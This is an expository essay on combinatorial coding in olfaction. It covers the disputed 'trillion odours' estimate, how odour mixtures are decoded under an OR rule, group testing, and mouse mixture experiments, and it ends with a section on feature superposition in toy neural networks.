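A receptor that is on for half of all natural odours must respond to fewer than half of all odorants, because natural odours are mixtures. If an odour contains s odorants and a receptor responds to a fraction f of all odorants, the receptor stays silent with probability (1 − f)^s. This equals one half when f is about (ln 2)/s. For odours with 30 components, f is 2.3%. An array that suits mixtures therefore gives single odorants small codewords, which reduces the number of odorants it can tell apart one at a time.

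### A trillion odours

The best-known attempt to count the odours humans can distinguish used the mathematics of constant-weight codes. In *Humans can Discriminate more than one Trillion Olfactory Stimuli*, Bushdid, Magnasco and colleagues (2014) set out to replace the traditional figure of 10,000 odours, which they traced to a 1927 paper. That paper proposed four elementary smells, each rated on a nine-point scale, which gives 9^4 = 6,561 possible patterns. Later writers rounded this up to 10,000, and some used it as the number of odorants that exist.

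The team took 128 odorants of matched intensity and made mixtures of 10, 20 or 30 of them in equal parts. They treated each mixture as a single item, not as a sum of known codewords to separate. In each test, a subject sniffed three vials, two with the same mixture and one with a different mixture, and had to pick the odd one out. The team diluted the vials by different amounts so that subjects could not rely on intensity. The analysis covered 26 people and 260 pairs of mixtures, 20 for each of 13 combinations of mixture size and overlap.

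The more components two mixtures shared, the harder they were to distinguish. According to a straight line fitted to the results, most subjects could tell two mixtures apart at better than chance if the mixtures overlapped by less than 51%. For mixtures of 30 components, about 15 had to differ.

To estimate the total number of distinguishable mixtures, Bushdid and colleagues treated each mixture as a point in a space, where the distance between two mixtures is the number of components that differ. There are 1.54 × 10^29 possible mixtures of 30 odorants chosen from 128. A ball with a radius of half the critical distance contains about 9 × 10^16 of them. Bushdid and colleagues divided the total by this number to estimate how many such balls would fit in the space, and got 1.72 trillion. They called this a lower limit, since there are many more than 128 odorants and mixtures can have more than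 30 components. The same calculation for individual subjects gave results from 78 million to 10^28.

### Why the number moves

Gerkin and Castro (2015), in *The number of olfactory stimuli that humans can discriminate is still unknown*, reanalysed the same data and found that the estimate depended on how many tests the team had happened to run. The team had derived the critical overlap by counting how often subjects did significantly better than guessing. With more tests, a smaller advantage over guessing becomes significant, so the critical distance shrinks and the number of balls rises sharply.

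| Mixture pairs per class | Significance threshold | Estimated number of odours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.05 | 4,560 |
| 20 (as in the experiment) | 0.05 | 2 trillion |
| 185 | 0.05 | 1.54 × 10^29 (every possible mixture) |
| 20 | 0.001 | 8,940 |

The results for larger samples depend on the assumption that new tests would go like the old ones. A sound estimate should become more precise with more data, but not climb until it reaches the maximum. I think this objection is enough to reject the number itself, whatever the true geometry of smell is.

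Gerkin and Castro also showed that the team had mistaken an upper limit for a lower one. A mixture of 30 odorants out of 128 has the same form as a codeword with 30 of 128 channels on, and dividing the number of possible mixtures by the number in a ball gives the Hamming bound, which no code can exceed. In the 50-channel example with at most two shared channels, the Hamming bound is 2,118,760/226 = 9,375, although the triples argument already rules out more than 1,960. The guaranteed minimum comes from the crossing-out argument that gave 210, which uses balls whose radius is the full critical distance. Applied to the smell data, that argument lowers the estimate from a trillion to about 10,000, the figure that the experiment was meant to replace.

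The error is clear in the extreme case where someone can distinguish only mixtures with no components in common. At most four such 30-component mixtures can be made from 128 odorants, but the team's formula gives 4,561.

### Different places, same smell

Even the corrected minimum depends on the assumption that mixtures in different balls smell different. In *On the dimensionality of odor space*, Meister (2015) argues that the experiment gives no reason to believe this. It tested only whether mixtures a certain distance apart tend to smell different, so a smell could recur elsewhere in the space. Meister compares the balls to pennies packed on a desk, where three colours are enough to make every penny differ from its neighbours, however many there are.

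Meister tried the method on three simulated senses for which the right answer was known:

- A microbe adds up the attractive and repellent odorants in a mixture and has one of three responses. It can distinguish three classes of odour, but the method gives about 900 billion.
- A model of human colour vision can distinguish a million colours by construction. The method gives more than 10^27.
- A model nose places every odour on a circle, with some noise, and can distinguish at most ten odours from one another. Its results on the odd-one-out tests closely match those of the human subjects.

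One of the paper's reviewers called the microbe example specious, because the microbe's poor discrimination follows from a definition that need not apply to a real nervous system. Meister answered that a test case should be simple and have a known answer. The colour model is harder to dismiss, because scientists understand colour vision well and the model still gives an estimate that is too high by a factor of 10^21. The circle model shows how little the data rule out, though it is not a serious theory of smell, since most people know more than ten smells.

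Showing directly that n odours are all distinct is difficult because an experimenter must compare n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 260 comparisons would cover only 23 odours. Studies of colour need fewer comparisons because colours vary in an orderly way along three dimensions. If one light looks redder than a second, and the second redder than a third, the experimenter can infer that the first and third differ without comparing them. Researchers have not agreed on dimensions of this kind for smell.

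Leslie Vosshall, one of the original team, compared the study to a census in an article from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, saying "We knocked on a few doors." The comparison fails if different mixtures can smell the same, because a census relies on different doors leading to different households.

### How many dimensions smell has

The original team replied that they had wanted an order of magnitude, not an exact number or a strict bound, and conceded that the terms "lower limit" and "upper bound" had been confusing. They also agreed that they should have stated their assumption that the space of smells is high-dimensional. They calculated that the result holds if smell has at least 25 dimensions, which they thought likely because the olfactory system keeps the signals of about 400 receptor types separate.

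Later evidence suggests that smell has fewer than 25 dimensions, but it is not conclusive. *The primacy model and the structure of olfactory space* cites work in which fewer than ten dimensions account for over 80% of the variation in human judgements of smell, and a model with about 20 parameters per odorant that predicts which different mixtures will smell the same. The remaining 20% of the variation could still contain many small differences that people can detect. Even if smell did have 25 dimensions, that would not answer Gerkin and Castro's statistical objection.

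Mixtures of about 30 varied odorants tend to smell alike even if they have no components in common, an effect called "olfactory white". Meister takes this as a sign that smell has perhaps 20 dimensions or fewer. *Implications for human odor sensing* instead takes it as a sign that people use nearly all of their 330 bits, because mixtures of more than about 35 odorants, drawn from 10,000, outnumber the 10^99 available patterns. Meister's reading is more convincing. When mixtures outnumber patterns, some mixtures must share one, but if mixtures were spread evenly across the patterns, two picked at random would still almost never share a pattern.

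No later estimate has settled the question. Kurian and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the total number of odours remains to be determined. Even so, *Why the Brain Cannot Be a Digital Computer* (2025) still uses the figure of a trillion, converting it to 40 bits and calling that "a conservative lower bound".

An animal with many receptor types may not distinguish many patterns. The bacterium *E. coli* has five types of chemical receptor, which as on/off channels would have 32 patterns. Meister notes that all five act on the concentration of a single signalling molecule, which controls how the bacterium moves. It needs several receptors because one protein could not bind all the relevant molecules tightly enough, and the same may be true of noses. The 2^N patterns of a receptor array are therefore an upper limit on what the animal can tell apart. Chemistry may also never produce most of these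 patterns. A fly that meets 10,000 odorants one at a time, each at a fixed concentration, has at most 10,000 patterns to distinguish, even though its 50 channels could form about 10^15.

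## What happens when odours are mixed

Natural odours are mixtures, and several often reach the nose together, so a single pattern of active glomeruli contains many codewords. This limits how much of the mixture an animal can recover.

### The OR rule

The *Combinatorial on/off Model for Olfactory Coding* treats a glomerulus as on if at least one component of the mixture would switch it on alone, which is a logical OR. Under this rule, adding an odorant can never switch a glomerulus off, and a glomerulus activated by three components looks the same as one activated by a single component.

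Suppose that each of k components activates w of the N glomeruli and that their codewords are unrelated. One component leaves any given glomerulus off with probability 1 − w/N, so all k leave it off with probability (1 − w/N)^k. On average, the mixture activates

N[1 − (1 − w/N)^k]

glomeruli. In the threshold model with N = 350, an odorant at 100 times its detection threshold has w = 115. Two such odorants together activate 192 glomeruli, five activate 302 and twelve activate 347. Each new component adds fewer than the last because most of the glomeruli it binds are already on.

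If k odorants are present, the next one switches on w(1 − w/N)^k new glomeruli on average. The model treats the next odorant as undetectable once this number falls below one, which happens at

k* = ln w / ln[N/(N − w)].

For N = 350 and w = 115, this is 4.74/0.398, or about 12.

The limit is gradual, because an odorant that activates one new glomerulus on average will often activate no new ones. With 12 odorants present, a thirteenth has about a 38% chance of leaving the pattern unchanged, in which case even a perfect observer could not detect it.

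Human performance is close to this number. In a 1999 experiment by Anthony Jinks and David Laing, 10 young adults could detect a familiar target odorant in mixtures of 12 but did worse than chance with 16, according to Drnovsek, Weitkamp and colleagues (2025), in *Detection of odorants in odour mixtures among healthy people and patients*.

The agreement is less impressive than it looks, because k* depends heavily on concentration, falling from 22 when components are at 10 times their threshold to about 8 at 1,000 times. The *Combinatorial on/off Model* uses about 100 times threshold, a value chosen to fit the result rather than taken from the experiment. A better test would be whether people can detect fewer components when each is stronger, as the model predicts.

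The value of w is also doubtful. Singh, Tchernookov and Balasubramanian (2019), in *What the odor is not*, cite data in which human receptors respond to about 4% of odorants. That would make w about 14 and k* about 65, so something other than crowded glomeruli would have to explain why people fail at 16.

### Naming the components

Noticing that a mixture has changed is easier than listing what is in it. Suppose a decoder knows the codewords of all M = 10,000 odorants and wants to work out which are present. It can rule out any odorant that has at least one silent glomerulus in its codeword, since that odorant would have switched the glomerulus on. Every odorant that is present passes this test. An absent odorant also passes if the others happen to have switched on all w of its glomeruli, which has a probability of about

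[1 − (1 − w/N)^k]^w.

Multiplying the probability of falsely detecting an absent odorant by the number of absent odorants, M − k, gives the expected number of false positives. The formula treats glomeruli as independent, which makes the results somewhat too high but does not change the pattern.

With N = 350 glomeruli and w = 35 active per odorant, ten odorants together activate about 65% of the glomeruli. The chance that an absent odorant's 35 glomeruli are all active is then 0.65 to the power of 35, or about 3 in 10 million, and the expected number of false positives is only 0.003. That number rises to 3 with 15 odorants and 107 with 20. Going from 10 odorants to 15 multiplies the errors by about a thousand, even though the share of active glomeruli rises only from 65% to 79%, because the formula raises that share to the 35th power.

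| Glomeruli per odorant (w) | 6 present | 10 present | 15 present | 20 present |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.3 | 5.6 | 18 | 39 |
| 12 | under 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| 35 | under 0.001 | 0.003 | 3 | 107 |
| 115 | 0.2 | 1,150 | 7,450 | 9,590 |

The table gives the expected number of absent odorants that look present. This number is high for codewords of 3 glomeruli because the odorants in the mixture can easily happen to activate all three glomeruli of an absent one. It is also high for codewords of 115, since a few odorants together activate almost all the glomeruli. The best codeword size w makes the mixture activate about half of the glomeruli, as in the ideal array of Zwicker and colleagues. This size is 23 glomeruli for mixtures of 10 odorants and 12 for mixtures of 20.

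At w = 115 and k = 12, where a person could supposedly still notice one more odorant, about 3,800 absent odorants look present, which makes the 12 real components hard to identify.

The number of false positives depends on how many odorants are checked for, as well as on the mixture. With w = 35 and 20 odorants in the air, an animal checking for one particular odorant has about a 1% chance of a false positive, while a decoder checking for all 10,000 odorants would make 107 such errors.

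### Superimposed codes and group testing

In 1964 William Kautz and Richard Singleton studied the mathematics of codes that combine by the OR rule. In what they called superimposed codes, no codeword is completely covered by any k others combined. With such a code, the decoder that rules out an odorant if any of its glomeruli is silent makes no mistakes for mixtures of up to k odorants.

The overlap limits that protect a code against noise can also provide this guarantee. If each codeword has five channels on and any two share at most one, four codewords can cover at most four of another codeword's five channels. When four items are present, every absent item therefore has at least one channel off, so the code can identify any four items at once. However, 50 channels can then encode at most 120 items. Allowing two shared channels raises the upper limit to 1,960 items, but reduces the number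 that the code is guaranteed to identify at once to two.

Kautz and Singleton also showed how to build such codes. For example, 49 channels can be divided into seven groups of seven, with both the groups and the channels within them numbered from 0 to 6. Each item has a formula a + bx + cx², where a, b and c are whole numbers from 0 to 6. For each x from 0 to 6, the item activates the channel in group x whose number is the remainder when the formula's value is divided by 7. There are 343 formulas, and any two give the same remainder for at most two values of x. Three other items can therefore cover at most six of an item's seven channels. This code identifies any three of the 343 items without error, using about as many channels as a fly has.

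Medical laboratories use the same mathematics in group testing. In 1943 Robert Dorfman proposed mixing blood samples from several army recruits and testing the mixture for syphilis, since a negative result clears everyone in the pool. Similarly, each receptor responds to a pool of odorants, so if it doesn't respond to a mixture, the mixture contains none of them. However, chemistry determines which odorants are in a receptor's pool, whereas a laboratory can choose which samples to combine.

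Pools that nobody designed aren't guaranteed to work for every mixture, but they can still work for nearly all of them. A code that may fail on rare mixtures needs far fewer channels than one that is guaranteed to work, because the number required grows roughly with k rather than k².

### Three ways to decode a mixture

Zhang and Sharpee built a decoder for such an undesigned code, in which each odorant binds each receptor at random with the same probability, so w is now an average. The decoder is one layer of neurons, one for each odorant. Each neuron takes input from every glomerulus that its odorant activates and fires only if all of them are on. The glomeruli compute an OR over the odorants in the mixture, and the neurons compute an AND over their glomeruli.

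False positives are fewest when each odorant has a probability of 1/(k + 1) of activating any given glomerulus, where k is the number of odorants in the mixture. This holds for any number of glomeruli. For mixtures of 15, each odorant should activate one glomerulus in 16. With 500 glomeruli and 10,000 odorants, the decoder then makes about 0.06 false positives per mixture. Random variation in w, the number of glomeruli an odorant activates, increases false positives, because a mixture is more likely to activate all the glomeruli of an absent odorant if that odorant binds few receptors. With 350 glomeruli and mixtures of 10, false positives are about 20 times as common as they would be if every odorant activated exactly 32 glomeruli.

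An on/off code needs enough channels to give each possible mixture its own pattern. For mixtures of 10 out of 10,000 odorants, this takes at least 112 channels. When mixtures are very sparse, Zhang and Sharpee's decoder needs about 1.9 times the minimum number of channels, which is good for a circuit with no feedback. In simulations with 500 channels and 1,000 odorants, the decoder made smaller errors than LASSO on very sparse mixtures but larger errors on denser ones. LASSO is a standard compressed-sensing method that reads summed responses and refines its answer over many steps.

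The formula also predicts that the share of glomeruli an odorant activates should match the share that feeds each neuron in the next layer. In the fruit fly, about 9% of glomeruli respond strongly to an odorant, and each neuron in the next layer receives input from 6.5% to 12.5% of all glomeruli. In the locust, both shares are about half. Zhang and Sharpee infer that flies are adapted to mixtures of about 10 odorants and locusts to single odorants. The inference about locusts is doubtful, since the plants they eat also give off mixtures.

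Singh and colleagues decode a mixture by using silent receptors to rule out odorants. If each receptor binds 5% of 10,000 odorants, one silent receptor rules out 500 of them, while an active one shows only that at least one of its 500 is present. With 500 receptors and a mixture of 10 odorants, about 300 receptors are silent. A typical absent odorant binds 25 receptors, of which about 15 are silent, so it is almost certain to be ruled out. The decoder identifies the entire mixture correctly about 99.8% of the time.

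For on/off channels, this decoder is the same as Zhang and Sharpee's, because eliminating an odorant if any of its receptors is silent means accepting it only if all of them are active. Singh and colleagues also estimate concentrations. Elimination leaves about 10 candidates, and there are about 200 active receptors. Each active receptor gives an equation relating the candidates' concentrations to its response, so there are more equations than unknowns and the decoder can solve for the concentrations. It can tolerate some false candidates, as long as they don't outnumber the active receptors, because the equations will assign them a concentration of zero.

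This version works well in simulations when each odorant binds more than about six receptors, and it handles the most complex mixtures when each binds 10 to 15. Singh and colleagues cite figures of about 12 receptors per odorant in humans and about 7 in the fruit fly.

For the third decoder, Zavatone-Veth, Masset and colleagues (2023) assume in *Neural Circuits for Fast Poisson Compressed Sensing in the Olfactory Bulb* that a receptor's average response is the sum of the components' contributions, instead of following the OR rule. The actual response varies randomly around this average, following the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of random events such as nerve impulses.

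The circuit starts with an estimate of each odorant's concentration, held in the granule cells of the bulb, and improves these estimates by feedback. Each mitral cell compares the input from its glomerulus with the input predicted from the estimates, and its firing rate settles at the ratio of actual to predicted input. If the ratio is above one for the receptors that an odorant binds, the estimate for that odorant rises. A constant downward pressure on all the estimates keeps most of them near zero, which builds in the assumption that few odorants are present.

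The team simulated 300 receptors and 1,000 possible odorants, with binding strengths drawn from a distribution fitted to 228 mouse glomeruli. They then measured how many odorants could be present before the circuit detected only half of them. Within one sniff (200 milliseconds), the limit was only a handful when each granule cell stood for one odorant. Spreading each odorant over many cells at random raised the limit to between 10 and 20. Arranging the spread to cancel the correlations between the odorants' receptor patterns raised it to 50 or 60. The random spread also reached 50 or 60, but took a full second.

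The figure of fifty odorants can't be compared directly with Singh and colleagues' results, because detecting half of the components is much easier than getting the whole mixture right. The best version of the circuit also relies on connections between mitral and granule cells that can be negative as well as positive, which Zavatone-Veth and colleagues concede is not entirely realistic. Still, the result shows that a circuit with feedback can be fast enough for a single sniff. One of the main objections to compressed sensing in the nose had been that such a circuit would be too slow.

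### What people can pick out

People are far worse than any of these decoders at naming the components of a mixture. Laing and G. W. Francis began this line of work with a 1989 study. Experimenters familiarised people with a set of odorants and their names, then asked which ones were in a mixture. People could identify three components, or at best four. Drnovsek and colleagues report that later studies found the same limit for mixtures of four to eight odorants, and that neither training nor the type of odour changed it. In *The analysis of odor mixtures by humans*, Jinks and Laing tested 14 people on stimuli of only one to four components, and they still had substantial difficulty. Laing and Jinks (2001) put the limit at three in *Psychophysical Analysis of Complex Odor Mixtures*.

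Overlap between codewords is a poor explanation for this limit. Even with w = 115, eight odorants leave enough glomeruli silent that any particular absent odorant has only a 0.8% chance of looking present. A person choosing from a short list of familiar names should therefore rarely pick an odorant that is absent. If the OR rule is even roughly right, the glomeruli contain information that people fail to use, perhaps because their memory or attention is limited.

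Drnovsek and colleagues tested the easier task of detecting one target. Ninety people who reported a normal sense of smell sniffed a target and then chose the jar that contained it. One task had two rounds with three jars to choose from, and the other had three rounds with two jars. A person counted as detecting the target only if they chose correctly in every round, which would happen by guessing 11% of the time in the first task and 12.5% in the second.

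In the largest mixtures, of seven or eight odorants, about half of the participants detected eugenol, which smells of cloves, and between 30% and 40% detected phenylethanol, which smells of roses. In the three-jar task, 58% of those who had a clear association with the rose smell detected it in at least three of the four mixture sizes, compared with 11% of those who did not. Both groups presumably had similar receptors, so this difference also suggests that much of the difficulty arises after the glomeruli. But this is only a correlation, and people with a keener sense of smell may also find odours easier to recognise.

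Large mixtures also become hard to tell apart, as in the "olfactory white" effect that Tali Weiss and colleagues described in 2012. The effect requires odorants of similar intensity, and PsyPost's *Sniff study suggests humans can distinguish more than 1 trillion scents* describes the resulting smell as neutral.

Under the OR rule, such mixtures activate nearly every glomerulus if w, the number each odorant activates, is large. With N = 350 and w = 35, a mixture of 30 odorants activates about 335 glomeruli, and two mixtures with no components in common differ in only about 28. With w = 14, which fits the 4% figure for human receptors, each mixture activates about 247 and the two differ in about 145. If activation is this sparse, the OR rule would not make the mixtures' glomerular patterns alike, so the convergence would have to come from later processing.

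### Mice at a cocktail party

Mice with thousands of trials of practice are much better than people at finding a target odour in a mixture. Rokni, Hemmelder and colleagues (2014), in *An Olfactory Cocktail Party*, trained 13 mice to lick a water spout when a mixture contained one of two target odorants. The mixtures had up to 14 components from a set of 16, and half of them contained a target. There were 49,149 possible mixtures, and more than 60% of those a trained mouse encountered were new to it, so the mice could not have memorised the answers.

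Over 30,400 trials, the mice were right 94% of the time with one component and 85% with 14. Each extra component lowered accuracy by about 0.75 percentage points. Performance fell almost to chance when the team replaced the target with an empty tube, which shows that the mice were relying on the target's smell.

More than 90% of the mice's errors were false alarms, as the OR rule predicts, since an all-or-nothing decoder never misses an odorant that is present but sometimes accepts one that is absent. However, the rewards also encouraged false alarms. A correct lick earned water and a wrong one led only to a five-second wait, so an unsure mouse was better off licking.

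Better evidence comes from the glomeruli, where Rokni and colleagues imaged responses to the 16 odorants in six other mice. They estimated how much of a target's pattern each background would cover. False alarms became more common as coverage increased, but only once it passed about 70%. The overall similarity between the mixture and the target predicted errors much less well. Mice therefore seem to have trouble when other odorants cover the target's codeword, though most of it can be covered before they make more errors.

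How well an odorant masked the target depended on its chemistry. Eight of the 16 odorants contained the same chemical group, tiglate. For mice with tiglate targets, each tiglate in the background lowered performance on trials without the target by 3.4 percentage points, while other odorants had no clear effect. The formulas for random codewords do not account for this because they treat all odorants as equally good masks.

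Singh and colleagues fitted their elimination decoder to these results, using 1,000 receptors and 10,000 odorants. They estimated the noise in the animals' decisions from the same data, so the excellent fit is not surprising. The model also predicts that performance should decline slowly up to about 27 components, then fall sharply and approach chance at about 37, which nobody had tested.

That sharp drop depends on a questionable assumption. Singh and colleagues tie the strength of a mouse's evidence to the probability of decoding the whole mixture correctly, out of 10,000 possible odorants. But the mouse only has to check for one of two targets. By their formula, an absent target has a 0.04% chance of looking present in a mixture of 37 odorants, and the chance reaches one half only at about 85 odorants. If a mouse performed well with 40 components, that would refute the assumption about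 how mice decide, but not the elimination decoder.

There is direct evidence that mice solve this task without decoding the whole mixture. According to Neuroscience News, Alexander Mathis, Rokni and colleagues (2016) trained a linear classifier to detect a target from glomerular responses. The classifier multiplies each response by a fixed weight, adds the results and classifies the target as present if the total exceeds a threshold. It matched the mice's performance using only about 15 glomeruli, less than 1% of the total, and about 100 training trials were enough. The mixture responses came from a model based on recordings of 72 glomeruli, according to the Murthy Lab, where the team worked.

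The researchers then trained the classifier only on single odours, and it did badly on mixtures. Mice with the same training failed in the same way. The mice seem to learn whatever boundary is good enough for the odours they meet. If they had a general ability to separate mixtures into their components, learning the target alone should have been enough. When odours come one at a time, half of the target's glomeruli may be enough to identify it, but a mixture can easily activate that half when the target is absent.

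### When one odorant blocks another

The OR rule fails if an odorant can switch a glomerulus off. Some odorants do this by occupying a receptor without activating it, and pharmacologists call such a molecule an antagonist. Suppose odorant A activates a receptor and odorant B only occupies it. Let a and b be their concentrations, each divided by the concentration at which that odorant alone would occupy half of the receptors. The response, as a fraction of its maximum, is then

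r = a/(1 + a + b).

With a = 1 and no B, the response is 1/2. Adding B at b = 3 reduces it to 1/5. If the glomerulus counts as on when its response is above 0.3, adding B switches it off, even though the concentration of A hasn't changed.

In 2020, Lu Xu and colleagues imaged about 10,000 sensory neurons at a time in intact tissue from the mouse nose. In many of the neurons that responded, one odorant weakened or strengthened the response to another. All eight odorants they tested activated some receptors and blocked others. *Paradoxical relationship between speed and accuracy in olfactory figure-background segregation* (2021) also calls such interactions widespread but says it is unclear how they affect the detection of a target odour.

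Earlier studies had found that glomeruli add up the responses to a mixture's components, and Rokni and colleagues relied on this in their estimates. This finding is easier to reconcile with the evidence for interactions if interactions depend on the mixture. *State-dependent representations of mixtures by the olfactory bulb* notes that interactions do not occur in every mixture but are prevalent when the target and background patterns overlap, as happens when there are many components. A test with two dissimilar odorants could easily miss these interactions.

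Antagonism causes errors in a decoder that rules out an odorant whenever any receptor it normally activates is inactive. Suppose an odorant activates 25 receptors and the rest of the mixture blocks each of them with a probability of 5%. The chance that all 25 stay active is 0.95^25, or 28%, so the decoder would miss the odorant almost three times out of four. Singh and colleagues model odorants competing for receptors, but every odorant that binds a receptor also activates it, so adding an odorant to the mixture never reduces a response. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues leave antagonism out and list this as a limitation.

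Zhang and Sharpee consider lowering the threshold of the readout neurons, so that an odorant counts as present when most, rather than all, of its glomeruli are on. If 20 of the 25 are enough, the decoder in the example misses an odorant only about once in 800 times. But with 500 glomeruli and 10 of 10,000 odorants present, the expected number of false positives rises from almost zero to about 0.6.

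Antagonism may also help by keeping some glomeruli off. Under the OR rule, a large mixture switches on so many that little information remains. Gautam Reddy and colleagues made this argument in 2018, and Xu's team also proposed that the interactions help animals distinguish complex mixtures. Both claims are plausible, but only for a decoder that has learned how mixtures behave. For a decoder that uses only the single-odorant codewords, a blocked glomerulus is an error. A linear classifier trained on real mixtures can give less weight to glomeruli that are often blocked, which may be one reason mice needed training on mixtures.

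Interactions between odorants continue beyond the receptors. Penker, Licht and colleagues (2020), in *Mixture Coding and Segmentation in the Anterior Piriform Cortex*, recorded from neurons in the mouse olfactory cortex and found that a normalisation model describes their responses to mixtures well. In this model, overall activity scales down each neuron's response, so the responses to a mixture's components do not simply add up. This keeps the cortex from saturating even when the glomeruli do, though it cannot restore information that the glomeruli have lost.

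Singh and colleagues suggest testing elimination directly by blocking one receptor type and seeing whether the animal behaves as if every odorant that activates it were absent, even though other receptors still detect those odorants. Deodorant manufacturers already try something similar. *Harnessing Odorant Receptor Activation to Suppress Real Malodor* (2025) describes products that make smells such as cat urine less noticeable by suppressing the receptors that respond to them. A weaker smell doesn't confirm the theory, because it would be expected under almost any code. The theory's distinctive prediction is that silencing just one of an odorant's many receptors would make the odorant seem absent.

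## How networks store features in overlapping directions

The dimensions of a network layer add their inputs, whereas a glomerulus under the OR rule does not. Written out feature by feature, the equation x = As for a layer's activations is

x = s_1 a_1 + s_2 a_2 + … + s_M a_M,

where s_j is the strength of feature j and a_j is its direction. The idea is older than language models. Klindt and colleagues trace its formal definition to the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky in 1990.

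Elhage and colleagues give a practical reason to expect networks to represent features as directions. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so it can pick out a feature in one step if that feature lies along a fixed direction. Features stored in other formats would take several layers to read.

### Reading one feature back

The simplest way to read feature i is to take the dot product of its direction with the activations, which means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. If every direction has length one, this gives

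a_i · x = s_i + Σ (a_i · a_j) s_j,

where the sum runs over all the other features. The first term is the correct answer and the sum is the interference. The dot product of two directions is 0 if they are perpendicular, 1 if they are identical and −1 if they are opposite. Only N directions can all be perpendicular in N dimensions, so if a layer has more features than dimensions, some of them must interfere.

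Networks can remove some of this interference with a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Suppose three features share two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart, so that the dot product of any two is −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the three readouts are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. The ReLU turns these into 1, 0 and 0, the features' actual strengths.

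With two features active at strength 1, the readouts are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so the ReLU outputs the right features at half their strength. If their strengths are 1 and 0.4, their readouts are 0.8 and −0.1, and the ReLU sets the weaker feature to zero. If all three features are equally active, they cancel, and the activations are the same as if no feature were active.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same arrangement with red, green and blue as the three features. A dark red (one third red, no green or blue) maps to the same point as a salmon pink (full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue). But if a colour may contain at most two of the three, each point corresponds to only one colour, so a better decoder than the ReLU could recover the strengths of any two features exactly.

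Removing positive interference takes a further step. Five directions in two dimensions can form a regular pentagon, where neighbours have a dot product of 0.31. When one feature is active at strength 1, its two neighbours read 0.31, which a ReLU leaves in place. The network can use a constant called a bias to subtract 0.31 from every readout before applying the ReLU. The active feature then reads 0.69, which longer direction vectors can scale back up to 1. The correction is exact only at full strength. After scaling, a feature at strength 0.5 reads 0.28, and one below 0.31 reads 0.

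The nose decoder that accepts an odorant only if all w of its glomeruli are on uses the same method. Each of its neurons sums w inputs and outputs zero if the total is w − 1 or less, which amounts to having a large negative bias.

### Two features in one dimension

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest possible case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Each of two features is independently on (1) with probability p and otherwise off (0). The layer has one dimension. When on, the first feature adds 1 to its value x and the second subtracts 1, so x = s_1 − s_2.

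A ReLU decoder reads the first feature as ReLU(x) and the second as ReLU(−x). It is correct when at most one feature is on. When both are on, they cancel, x is 0, and the decoder misses both. This happens with probability p².

To judge how good this is, compare the average squared error for one feature, p², with the feature's variance, p(1 − p). The share of the variance that the decoder explains is

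R² = 1 − p²/[p(1 − p)] = 1 − p/(1 − p).

This is 89% when p = 0.1 and 99% when p = 0.01, so it approaches 100% as the features become rarer.

A linear decoder, which can only multiply x by a number and add a constant, never explains more than half of each feature's variance. Its best estimate of the first feature is p + x/2. When only the second feature is on, x is −1 and the estimate is p − 1/2, but the correct value is 0. The second feature contributes as much variance to x as the first, and a linear decoder cannot remove it. Making the features rarer reduces the signal and the interference equally, so R² stays at 1/2.

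Instead of sharing, the network could store one feature perfectly and always report the other as off. The total squared error is then p, compared with 2p² for the shared code, so sharing is better whenever p is below 1/2. The comparison is fairer if the decoder guesses the average value p for the missing feature. This lowers the error to p(1 − p), so sharing is better only if p is below 1/3.

### The 2022 toy models

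Earlier interpretability papers had speculated about superposition, but Elhage and colleagues knew of no clear demonstration of it in a neural network. Their toy models provided one. Each model takes a list of M feature strengths, compresses it into N dimensions with a matrix A, and tries to rebuild the list as

ReLU(AᵀAs + b),

where b is a list of biases. The entries of AᵀA are the dot products between the feature directions, so this is the readout described above, applied to every feature at once. On each input, a feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Training adjusts A and b to minimise the squared error, and some features count for more than others.

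How the model stored five features in two dimensions depended on how often the features were active. When they were always active, the model gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each was inactive 80% of the time, it stored the four most important as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. A model without the ReLU stored only as many features as it had dimensions, however rarely the features were active.

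The error explains the difference. For the linear model, it is roughly

Σ I_i (1 − |a_i|²)² + Σ I_j (a_i · a_j)²,

where I_i is the importance of feature i and the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. The first sum is the cost of leaving features out and the second is the cost of interference. In a linear model, the interference from an extra feature always costs at least as much as storing it saves. With a ReLU, and only one feature active at full strength, the second sum becomes

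Σ I_j ReLU(a_i · a_j + b_j)².

Negative interference now causes no error. As features become sparser, a larger share of the inputs with any features have only one, so this error is avoided more often.

Elhage's team trained its smallest models with two features and one dimension, varying the features' sparsity and relative importance. Each model either dropped the second feature, gave it the dimension to itself, or stored it in the opposite direction to the first. The switch between these arrangements was abrupt. The team also calculated each arrangement's error directly and found that the best arrangement changes where two error curves cross.

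Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI replicated the basic results, with some qualifications. Redwood found that the boundaries differ considerably with other activation functions. Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved a version without biases and found another arrangement, in which two important and frequently active features point in the same direction, so the model cannot distinguish them.

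### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

Elhage and colleagues also trained models with 400 equally important and equally sparse features in 30 dimensions. To measure how much of a dimension each feature gets, they divided the squared length of its vector by the total squared overlap of all features, including itself, with that vector's direction. For two features pointing in opposite directions, this gives 1/(1 + 1), or one half. The features clustered at a few such fractions, each corresponding to a regular shape.

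| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Dimensions per feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these shapes are also solutions to the Thomson problem of how mutually repelling electrons arrange themselves on a sphere. Larger models combined many small shapes in perpendicular subspaces, so each feature interfered with only a few others. Elhage's team warned that some of this structure seemed "too elegant to be true" and might be specific to the toy model.

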